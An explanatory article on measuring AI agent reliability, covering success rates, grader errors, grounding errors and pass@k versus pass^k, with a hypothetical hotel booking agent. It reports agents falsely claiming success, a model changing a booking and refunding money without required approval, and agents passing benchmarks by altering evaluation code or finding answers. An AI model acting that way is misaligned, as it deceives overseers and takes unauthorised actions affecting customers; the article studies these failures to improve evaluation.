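# Measuring the reliability of language-model automation: task success rates, retry counts and grounding errors

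## The three measures and what each one counts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Developers connect these models to other software to build agents, which carry out whole tasks such as changing a hotel booking, repairing a fault in a program or directing a robot. To test an agent's reliability, an evaluator runs it several times on each of a set of tasks with known correct outcomes, and can then report three numbers. The task success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes its task. The retry count is the number of times the agent, or the software around it, repeats something after a failure. The grounding error rate is the share of actions that the environment cannot carry out or that rest on something the agent has no evidence for, such as a room type the hotel does not offer.

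### From a model to a system that acts

A model on its own only produces text. To make it act, a developer wraps it in a harness, software that sends the model its instructions, lists the tools it may use, passes messages back and forth, handles errors and limits the number of steps. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model outputs a call to it, such as one that searches for free rooms or refunds a card. The environment is whatever the tools read and change. For a booking agent, it is the hotel's database and the guest in the chat. In tests, a second model often simulates the guest.

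The harness gives the model a task, and the model requests one action in a format the harness can read. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text so far. The model reads all of that text and makes its next request, and this loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent at step t as having a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), the record of everything observed and done, and taking action a_t with probability π(a_t | c_t). *ReAct* added a way for the model to write down thoughts, which change nothing in the environment but join the context for later steps. In one household game, an agent without thoughts kept issuing actions that depended on a pepper shaker being in a sink, although the sink held none.

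A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 software faults in two harnesses. It repaired 63.5% of them with one harness and 34.9% with the other.

The measures have different origins. *ReAct*, by Yao and colleagues, built on 2022 robot-planning work by Ahn and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, in which a language model proposed actions from a text description of the scene and a controller chose or executed them. In that setting, a plan can fail because it names an object that is not in the room. *ReAct* reported success rates 34 percentage points higher on a household game and 10 points higher on a shopping site than systems that had learned by imitation or reinforcement. Scoring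 by single tries, or pass@1, comes from code generation, and Bjarnason and colleagues trace it to papers by Kulal and colleagues in 2019 and Chen and colleagues in 2021. Benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 then applied it to agents with tools: SWE-bench for faults in real code, GAIA for general assistance, and τ-bench for customer service. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit Chen's group with the standard estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the τ-bench group with pass^k, the chance that all k do. They treat retries, along with tool calls and token use, as secondary measures of the resources used to achieve a success.

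### Why one run succeeds and the next fails

A run is everything the system does with one task, from a clean starting state until it stops. Two runs of the same task by the same agent can end differently, most obviously because the model's output involves chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software that serves the model draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

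In practice it does not, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition matters. On a computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and its arithmetic routines add in a different order for different batch sizes. The server's load therefore affects the rounding, which occasionally changes which token is most likely. Thinking Machines sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000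 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test such routines took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

Few evaluators can apply that remedy to a commercial model, because the provider runs the server. The provider may also update the model or replace its routines without notice, so *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tests any two methods it compares on the same day. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept only the default temperature, and setting it to zero on earlier models "never guaranteed identical outputs".

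This matters for agents because they work in a loop, so a single odd token becomes part of the context for every later action. In an essay, such a token is usually harmless. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 coding runs and compared them token by token. In one pair, at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a component of Django, a web framework. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. From the 94th, the model planned to search for the component in one run and to check the source code in the other. In one run it then looked inside a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other it searched the whole directory, found the right spot and passed the tests.

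Setting the temperature to zero delayed such splits but did not prevent them. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point at which two runs diverged moved from the 5th token to the 56th. The spread between repeated scores did not shrink, and the model's success rate in that harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to make results repeatable may therefore gain little repeatability and measure a weaker agent than the one users will have.

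Some variation comes from outside the agent's model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) names the behaviour of external services and the design of the scoring function as sources. When a second model grades the runs, its verdicts can also vary. On *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, three complete repeats with GPT-5.4 gave success rates with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points. Grading one fixed set of GPT-5.4 recordings three times, in a somewhat different set-up, gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but the grader's share of the variation is not negligible.

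### One log, three numbers

In a hypothetical example, a hotel tests a booking agent on three tasks, running each one five times and resetting the database before every run.

| Task | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a booking to new dates | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Book the cheapest room with free cancellation | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Drop one night of a stay and refund it | 5 | 0 | 0% |
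| All tasks | 15 | 8 | 53% |

The agent makes 120 tool calls over the 15 runs, an average of eight per run. Nine of the calls, spread across six runs, are invalid or ungrounded.

The task success rate is the average of the success rates for each task, (100% + 60% + 0%) / 3 = 53%. Here it equals the pooled rate, 8 successes in 15 runs, because every task has the same number of runs. If the hotel had run the date change 15 times and succeeded every time, the pooled rate would be 18 of 25, or 72%, but the average over tasks would still be 53%. The average over tasks is safer to use because it can't be raised just by repeating the easy task.

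A manager deciding whether to switch the agent on can read 53% as the share of requests that will come out right only if guests ask for the three things equally often. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the overall rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. With the same agent and the same log, if 90% of real requests were date changes and the other two made up 5% each, the expected rate would be 0.90 × 100% + 0.05 × 60% + 0.05 × 0% = 93%.

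The manager can see from the retry count how much work each success took. An attempt is one try at the whole task within a run. A retry is any repetition after a failure, whether of a network call, a badly formatted message, a single action or the whole task, so a retry count means little unless its level is stated. The harness in this example allows one attempt per run, so the log contains no whole-task retries. The agent may still have repeated single calls, and those repeats would be among the 120. If the harness had allowed three attempts, a 53% success rate would describe a slower and more expensive agent, and a retry might have charged a guest's card twice.

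The manager divides 9 by 120 to get a grounding error rate of 7.5% of calls. Counted by runs, the rate is 6 of 15, or 40%. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives. An ungrounded call differs from an invalid one, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, in that the booking system might well accept it even if it quotes a loyalty number the guest never supplied. The manager uses this rate to look for problems that the success rate can miss, because a run may reach the right result on bad evidence. Yao and colleagues found such cases when they read samples of question-answering runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning underlay 6% of the correct answers from *ReAct* and 14% of those from a model that reasoned without looking anything up.

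### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can ever do it, and reliable if it does it each time. The booking agent can find the cheapest cancellable room, since it did so three times, but a guest cannot count on getting one. It looks both capable and reliable on date changes, but has shown neither capability nor reliability on the partial refund.

Five runs are weak evidence for either conclusion. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed in all five runs with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, and an agent that succeeds 20% of the time has the same chance of failing all five. Repeated failure can also mean that the task is broken. Anthropic advises that this is the most likely explanation when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, say a hundred. The hotel should check that the refund is possible with the tools it supplied before concluding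 that the agent can't do the task.

A success rate alone does not separate the two properties, as Bjarnason and colleagues' data show. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of its tasks on average, and its score for the whole benchmark had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points across repeated runs. Over five runs, however, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time. The outcome varied between runs on 37.4% of the tasks, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. The stronger Devstral-2, in the harness that suited it, solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so its outcome still varied on more than a quarter of the tasks.

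The same gap appears in newer commercial models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task on GAIA and on 26 error-free τ-bench tasks. They score each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so a task scores 1 if its outcome never changes and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. For the booking log this gives 1, 0.04 and 1, an average of 0.68. The refund that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, so the score must be reported alongside the success rate. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Overall reliability, a broader score that also covers altered conditions and the agents' stated confidence, rose only a little over the two years, while accuracy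 rose a good deal. The study used a single harness for each benchmark, and a different one might have given different results.

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it works alone. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the same study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. That range is their judgement rather than a measurement, and a hotel could reasonably accept less. But a hotel that wanted 99.9% would learn almost nothing from five successful date changes, because an agent with an 80% success rate would also get all five right about one time in three.

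## Deciding whether a run succeeded

The booking agent's log records eight successes in 15 runs. Every figure drawn from that log depends on the grader, which is whoever or whatever decided which runs succeeded. The grader can be the agent's own report, a comparison with a fixed list of actions, a second language model, a person, or a program that inspects the records the run left. A grader can pass a run that failed or fail a run that succeeded, and either mistake changes the success rate.

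### The agent's own report

Most runs end with a message about how the task went, so the easiest way to grade a run is to trust that message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a case where the message is false. A traveller asks for a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent looks up the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

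Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, compared language models' reports of whether they had succeeded with the actual outcomes of about 1,500 runs. Four models each controlled a simulated robot, an arm on a mobile base, in a two-room home. The model moved the robot by calling tools and ended each task with a call reporting success or failure, which the study calls the model's believed success. The simulator tracked the position of every object, so the researchers could check each report. In one task the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. In the other it had to swap the mug and the cube, which required first setting one of them down somewhere else.

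Three of the four models completed the cupboard task in every run, and Qwen3 Coder did so in 80% of runs. On the swap, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of 81 runs, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2% of 320, DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5% of 306 and Claude 4 Sonnet in all 16. The researchers present the models' reports as confusion matrices, which sort runs by reported and actual outcome. DeepSeek reported success every time, so its matrix for the swap contains 231 correct reports of success and 75 false ones.

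| | Reported success | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actually succeeded | 231 | 0 |
| Actually failed | 75 | 0 |

An evaluator who relied on these reports would have recorded a success rate of 100% whatever the true rate was, which in this case was 75.5%. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success in some of their failed runs. Some of the failures were refusals, in which the model took the task to be finished before starting it and did nothing through ten requests. Claude had no failures to misreport, but it had only 16 runs, and an agent with an 85% success rate would succeed in all 16 about 7% of the time.

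False reports can also harm a system's later runs. This robot saved its reports in a memory that it could search. Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at the swap as memories accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that failures stored as successes caused the decline.

### Action lists, judging models and people

An evaluator can instead list the calls that a correct run should make and compare them with the calls the agent made. An example from Microsoft shows how this can misjudge a run. A test for the quiet-room task might require the agent to look up the booking, look up the guest's profile, change the booking and update the support ticket, in that order. The test would fail an agent that read the ticket first, skipped an unnecessary profile lookup, or repeated a lookup after a temporary error, even if the final booking was correct. A test that compares only the names of the calls would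 also pass an agent that wrote the wrong preference into the booking.

A judging model can read a transcript and allow for different ways of completing a task, but most of its errors may be of one kind. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, check for invented facts in 19,390 messages written by simulated customers. Where the models disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds. Two people then reviewed 60 messages the models had cleared and 60 they had flagged, without knowing which were which. Both reviewers agreed with all 60 clearances, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other only 30. The final labels after debate matched the reviewers' agreed answers on 94 of the 120 messages, while Claude Opus 5 on its own matched 96, so the debate brought no visible gain. These rates are for single messages and don't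 carry over directly to judging whole runs, but they are a good reason to test a judging model against human reviewers before trusting it.

Such tests usually use human judgment as the standard, though it is also imperfect. The two reviewers agreed on 114 of the 120 messages before discussing the other six. Volume is a larger obstacle to human review, since Li and colleagues' main experiment produced 10,140 runs for each model.

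### Checking the records: ThinkingBox

When a task is meant to change records, a program can check the records to decide whether the run succeeded. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer-service agents by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state written in advance. ThinkingBox, a test environment built by Li and colleagues at Microsoft, extends this approach to 507 tasks at five fictional companies, including a hotel group and a car insurer.

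1. The software creates a private session and loads the task's starting records. In the quiet-room task, the list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. Every run gets fresh records, so no run can affect another.
2. The agent receives the company's policy and the customer's opening request, and works through the tools. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer. It has a short list of facts, such as the booking reference, which it gives only when the agent asks, and it cannot see the tools, the database or the checks. It sends at most ten follow-up messages.
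3. When the conversation ends, the software extracts the side effects, meaning everything the run changed in the records. Li and colleagues write this as e = Δ(s_0, s_T, ρ), where s_0 is the starting state, s_T the final state and ρ the record of what happened in between.
4. A set of checks c_1 to c_m then examines the final state, the side effects and, for some tasks, the final message. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product, V = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m. A single failed check therefore fails the run.
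5. The software closes the session and discards its records.

The main check compares the whole database with the expected one, so it catches missing changes, wrong values and extra changes. The quiet-room run passes only if the preference is on the booking and the ticket is closed with the right resolution. The agent must also tell the guest that the room is subject to availability. No database field records this, so ThinkingBox asks a judging model a single yes-or-no question about it. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have such a question.

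Checking for extra changes matters as much as checking for missing ones. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletarì, 2026) reports a case in which a traveller with a $1,450 booking asks to move from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. The model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs. It switched the room, refunded money, closed the ticket and told the traveller that the change was complete. A grader that checked only for the new room would have passed all 15 runs. Microsoft then trained the model on other tasks, using ThinkingBox's verdicts as the reward, and afterwards the model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 runs.

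This kind of verdict covers little beyond the company's records. On the other 477 tasks, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. A run can also fail when the customer is satisfied. In one, a customer asked for news of a ticket about a missing parcel, got an accurate answer and replied "Thanks, that solves it." The run failed because policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated. Li and colleagues also left out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, though real support desks have to handle them. They counted server errors and crashes as failures along with the agent's own mistakes, so an evaluator who wants to know about the agent's decisions should count the two separately.

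### Faults in the tasks and the answer keys

A check of the final records is reliable only if the expected records are correct. The 50 airline tasks in τ-bench are the best-documented example of this problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested on only 26 of them because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24. Before learning of that work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did their own search and found faults in 25, as they report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). In nine tasks the answer key conflicted with the policy given to the agent, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. In the worst cases, an agent could pass only by breaking the policy, for example by cancelling a flight it was forbidden to cancel.

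Scores rose sharply without the faulty tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard for all 50 tasks, lists 13 agents with accuracies from 21.3% to 58.8%, averaging 44.4%. In Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers only the 26 sound tasks, accuracies range from 32.1% to 83.1% and average 62.0%. If the 13 agents are the same in both, they passed only about 25% of their runs on the 24 faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found that the average chance of succeeding in five out of five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents' stated confidence also proved more accurate than it had seemed, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

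Some of this rise may reflect how people look for faults. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. Checking those tasks is a sensible way to find correct runs marked as failures, but it is unlikely to find failed runs marked as correct.

A simple way to find tasks that an agent can pass without doing any work is to grade an agent that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. It scored this high because 19 of the 50 tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On the same 50 tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 30% for GPT-5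 and 44% for Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 is plainly more useful than an agent that does nothing, despite its lower score, so these scores don't measure the share of useful work an agent completes.

The same weakness is much smaller in τ-bench's retail tasks, where Zhu and colleagues put it at 6%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the published grader passed an empty run on 5 of 115 retail tasks, or 4%. The grader correctly failed a recorded run that had originally passed, after the content of a single database entry was corrupted with its format left intact. Tests like these need almost no compute, since no model has to run.

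Zhu and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks against two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the task is done. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed the first condition and seven failed the second. Some of the resulting scores were too high and others too low. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, overstated success by about 31 percentage points because its automatic tests varied too little. In one part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, so a leading agent's score was 28 points too low.

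### Correcting a success rate for grader error

If an evaluator knows how often the grader is wrong, the true success rate can be recovered from the observed one. Let p be the true rate. Let a be the false-fail rate, the share of successful runs that the grader fails, and b the false-pass rate, the share of failed runs that it passes. A share p of all runs succeed, and the grader passes 1 − a of those. A share 1 − p fail, and it passes b of those. The observed rate q is the sum:

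q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Collecting the terms in p gives q = b + p(1 − a − b), and therefore

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

provided that a + b is less than 1.

Li and colleagues' records show how large b can be for a careless grader. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 34.4% passed ThinkingBox's checks and 79,853 failed. Li and colleagues counted how many of those failures each of three weaker graders would have passed. The last column below applies the formula with a = 0, which assumes that the weaker graders pass every run that really succeeded.

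| The weaker grader passes a run if | False-pass rate b | Observed success rate q |
|---|---|---|
| it ends with a completion marker and no question | 84.9% | 90.1% |
| it also made a call that changes records | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| its last tool response also contained no error | 67.2% | 78.5% |

Even the strictest of the three would have more than doubled the success rate.

To illustrate the correction, suppose the hotel uses a model to judge its booking agent's runs, and a member of staff checks 200 of them picked at random. She marks 120 as successes, of which the judge failed 6, so a = 5%. She marks the other 80 as failures, of which the judge passed 16, so b = 20%. The hotel then tries a cheaper agent, and the judge passes 35% of its runs. The corrected rate is (0.35 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%, so the judge's figure is nearly double the corrected one.

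With the same judge, an observed 80% needs no correction, because the two kinds of error cancel out, and an observed 92% corresponds to a true 96%. The judge overstates true success rates below 80% and understates those above it. An agent that never succeeds would score 20%, and one that never fails would score 95%. Because that range is only 75 points wide, a true gap of 20 points between two agents shows up as 15. A hotel could not confirm 99.9% reliability with this judge, however many runs it did, unless it knew the judge's error rates to within a fraction of a point.

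The estimate of b, 16 in 80, is imprecise, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The cheaper agent's true rate would be 25% if b were 15%, and 14% if b were 25%.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same errors on the new agent as on the old one, which can be badly wrong. On the τ-bench airline tasks, the do-nothing agent passes 38% without completing any, which suggests b = 38%. Putting GPT-5's 30% pass rate into the formula then gives a negative success rate. An idle agent's false-pass rate does not apply to an agent that acts, because an agent that wrongly changes a non-refundable ticket fails a task that the idle agent passes. An evaluator should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each agent, and ideally for each type of task.

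Reviewers often check equal numbers of passes and fails, as Li and colleagues did with flagged and cleared messages. Such a sample gives the share of passes that are right and the share of fails that are wrong, but not a and b directly. The true rate is then q × (share of passes that are right) + (1 − q) × (share of fails that are wrong). The same calculation works for the customer messages. The models flagged 6.3% of them and people confirmed about half of the flags they checked, so about 3% of all messages contain invented facts, if the models missed none. But although all 60 of the clearances that people checked were correct, that result is compatible with an error rate of 6%. Since the models cleared 93% of all messages, such an error rate would add more than 5 points. The reviewers would have learned more by checking fewer flags and more clearances.

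### Passes gained by exploiting the grader

An agent can also cause grading errors by satisfying the grader without doing the task. Kirgis and colleagues gathered cases of this from published run logs and the reports of several testing organisations. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online or found the solution in files they should not have been able to access. Others returned fixed answers that passed the tests, exploited bugs in the scoring, or altered the evaluation code so that it recorded a success. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs.

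Such passes are false passes, so they raise b, by an amount that varies between agents. Suppose an agent completes half its tasks and exploits the grader in 30% of the runs it would otherwise fail. Its observed rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. If its successor also completes half the tasks but exploits the grader in 50% of the rest, the observed rate rises to 75%, although the new agent completes no more of the hotel's tasks. Kirgis and colleagues expect more capable agents to find more such shortcuts. If they are right, a correction based on an older agent's errors will underestimate b by more with each new model. The problem is worse where developers use the grader's verdict as a training reward, as Microsoft did, because training then favours whatever the grader passes.

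Kirgis and colleagues argue against counting a run as a success when the agent passes by an unforeseen shortcut, because a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in use, where the shortcut may not exist. Some evaluators would count the run, since finding the shortcut is itself a sign of ability. For a success rate, the first argument is stronger, because an agent that edits the test has not done the task. Better-built benchmarks help, but designers cannot foresee every exploit, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the logs of runs, with a model judging most of them and people checking a sample of its labels. They advise first counting how often exploits occur in passed and in failed runs. If nearly all of them occur in failed runs, the success rate is not much inflated.

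## Success rates over repeated runs

After a grader has marked every run, an evaluator combines the marks into a score. The booking agent's 53% is the average chance that a single run succeeds. Evaluators use two other scores for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that the agent completes a task at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it gets the same request right for k guests in a row.

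### What pass@k and pass^k are for

Suppose an agent completes a certain task with probability p on every run, and that the runs are independent of each other.

- pass@1 is p, the probability that a single run succeeds.
- pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the remainder.
- pass^k is p^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

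To score a whole benchmark, the evaluator computes the chosen metric for each task and averages it over all tasks. The average pass@1 is the task success rate.

The gap between the scores widens quickly as k grows. If p is 90%, at least one of 20 runs is almost certain to succeed, but all 20 succeed only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). For a 90% chance of 20 successes in a row, an agent needs a p of about 99.5%.

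Pass@k, which Chen and colleagues used to score programs written by a language model, suits work where someone can collect many candidates and has a reliable way to check them. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, test them all and keep one that passes. Pass^k, which comes from τ-bench, suits customer service, where each customer gets one run and many customers bring the same request. If 20 guests ask to move a booking to new dates, pass^20 is the chance that all 20 end up with the right booking.

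A high pass@k is of little use to the hotel. An evaluator can compare the database with an answer key to see which of 20 runs succeeded, but a booking system in daily use has no answer key. Without a reliable check, the hotel could only pick one of the 20 results at random, and its chance of success would equal pass@1.

### Estimating the scores from a log

An evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of N runs succeeded. Substituting c/N for p is a simple but imperfect way to estimate pass^2. Three of five runs succeeded at booking the cheapest cancellable room, so this method gives a pass^2 of (3/5)² = 36% for that task.

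A better way is to count pairs of runs. If the successful runs are A, B and C and the failed runs are D and E, there are ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of them (AB, AC and BC), so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 = 30%. At least one run succeeds in every pair except DE, so the estimate of pass@2 is 9/10 = 90%.

The same count works for groups of any size. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from N. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(N − c, k) contain only failures, so

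estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(c, k) counts as zero if c is smaller than k, and likewise for C(N − c, k).

Both estimates are unbiased, which means that they would average out to the true value if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times. Suppose each group of k runs scores 1 if all its runs succeed and 0 otherwise. Since the runs are independent, each group's expected score is p^k. The average score over all the groups, C(c, k) / C(N, k), has the same expected value, even though the groups overlap. The argument for pass@k is the same, except that a group scores 1 if it contains at least one success.

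Milletarì and Kundu show why substituting c/N for p gives biased estimates. The substitution amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same run can appear twice in a group. The five runs form 25 ordered pairs of this kind, and nine of them, or 36%, are double successes. Three of those nine, AA, BB and CC, count a single success twice, so the method tends to overstate pass^k. It also understates pass@k, giving 84% here instead of 90%, because DD and EE each count a single failure twice.

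This bias can be large when k is large. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%, the true pass^20 is 12%, but the substitution method gives 26% on average from 20 runs.

The unbiased estimates need at least k runs per task, so the hotel can't estimate pass^20 from five runs. When k equals N, each task's estimated pass^k is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs gets the same estimate as a task with none. A smaller k gives a finer score. For example, a task with 15 successes in 20 runs has an estimated pass^5 of 19%.

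### Why tasks of unequal difficulty change the result

For the booking log with k = 2, the estimates are as follows.

| Task | Successes in 5 runs | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a booking to new dates | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Book the cheapest room with free cancellation | 3 | 90% | 30% |
| Drop one night of a stay and refund it | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over tasks | | 63% | 43% |
| Calculated from the 53% average | | 78% | 28% |

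The last row shows the result of averaging the success rates across tasks before applying the formulas. With p = 53%, 1 − (1 − p)² is 78% and p² is 28%. These would be the scores of an agent that succeeds 53% of the time on every task, which is not the agent being evaluated.

The real agent's successes are concentrated in certain tasks. A run picked at random from the log has a 53% chance of success. A successful run is probably from the date change, which supplied five of the eight successes, so another run of the same task is likely to succeed too. The chance that it does is 5/8 × 100% + 3/8 × 2/4 = 81%, and the chance that both runs succeed is 53% × 81%, or the 43% in the table. Squaring 53% would assume that the second run has only a 53% chance, even though a first success makes it more likely that the task is one the agent often completes.

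Failures cluster in the same way, so a second try succeeds on fewer of the failed tasks than the average success rate suggests. The average of p² over tasks equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p, which measures how much p differs between tasks. That variance raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount, here about 15 percentage points. For larger k the two shifts are no longer equal, but with the average success rate held fixed, more difference between tasks always raises pass^k and lowers pass@k.

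### Twenty runs of each ThinkingBox task

The effect is far larger in ThinkingBox-Bench, the set of 507 office tasks with database checks described in an earlier section. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task. The simulated customer's wording varied between runs, so a model that passes all 20 runs of a task has handled 20 slightly different conversations. The table gives the results for five of the 18 models.

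| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) | 30.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 38 (7.5%) | 10.9% |

The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues estimated pass^20 by the substitution method. They knew this method was biased but preferred it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with a failure, and so barely distinguishes the weaker models. Under the substitution method, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs adds 0.95^20, or 0.36 of a task, to the total.

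This explains an apparent conflict over Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Its pass^20 of 10.9% looks like 55 of the 507 tasks, but PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of Microsoft's later training work, reports that the model passed 38 tasks every time. Both figures come from the same version of the test. Li and colleagues' table also lists 38 tasks, or 7.5%, and the remaining 3.4 points come from partial credit for tasks that the model nearly always passed.

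The figure for Claude Opus 5 seems to be an exception. Its published 47.53% matches the plain count, 241 out of 507. Under the substitution method, even one task with 19 successes would have raised the figure to 47.60%, and Opus 5 had 160 tasks with mixed results. Comparing its 47.5% with Kimi-K3's 17.6% therefore probably means comparing two different estimates. On the plain count, Kimi-K3 has 13.4%, and the gap is 34 points instead of 30.

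### Where the failures fall

If all 507 tasks were equally hard for Opus 5, each run would succeed with probability 0.665, and the model would pass a given task 20 times in a row with probability 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. At that rate, the expected number of tasks passed 20 times in a row would be less than one. Opus 5 did this on 241 tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in a minority of tasks.

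Opus 5 failed about 3,400 of its 10,140 runs, and most of those failures (2,120) came from 106 tasks that it never passed. It passed 241 tasks every time. The outcome varied on the remaining 160 tasks (32%), compared with 408 (80%) for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3's success rate is only nine points lower, but on most requests a customer could not know in advance whether it would succeed.

This pattern comes mostly from differences between tasks at the same company rather than differences between the five fictional companies. Opus 5's success rate ranged from 50% at the hotel group to 81% at the retailer. If every task had its company's average success rate, Opus 5's pass^20 would be only about 0.3%.

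Most of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed are possible. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it must have passed at least 75 of those 106. Broken tasks, a common reason for repeated failure, can't explain Opus 5's failures on those 75 unless the checks also passed some of Kimi-K3's runs by mistake. Opus 5 may have made the same error every time, for instance by misreading a company rule in the same way.

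Concentrated failures are easier for a business to work around. If a company gave its staff the tasks that a model never passed and left the rest to the model, Opus 5's success rate would rise from 66.5% to 84% on its remaining 401 tasks. Kimi-K3's would rise only from 57% to 61%, because there are few tasks it never passed. Both results are somewhat optimistic, since the same runs are used to choose the tasks and to score the model, and real customers' requests aren't labelled by task. Some of the 241 tasks that passed all 20 runs will also fail eventually, since a task with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

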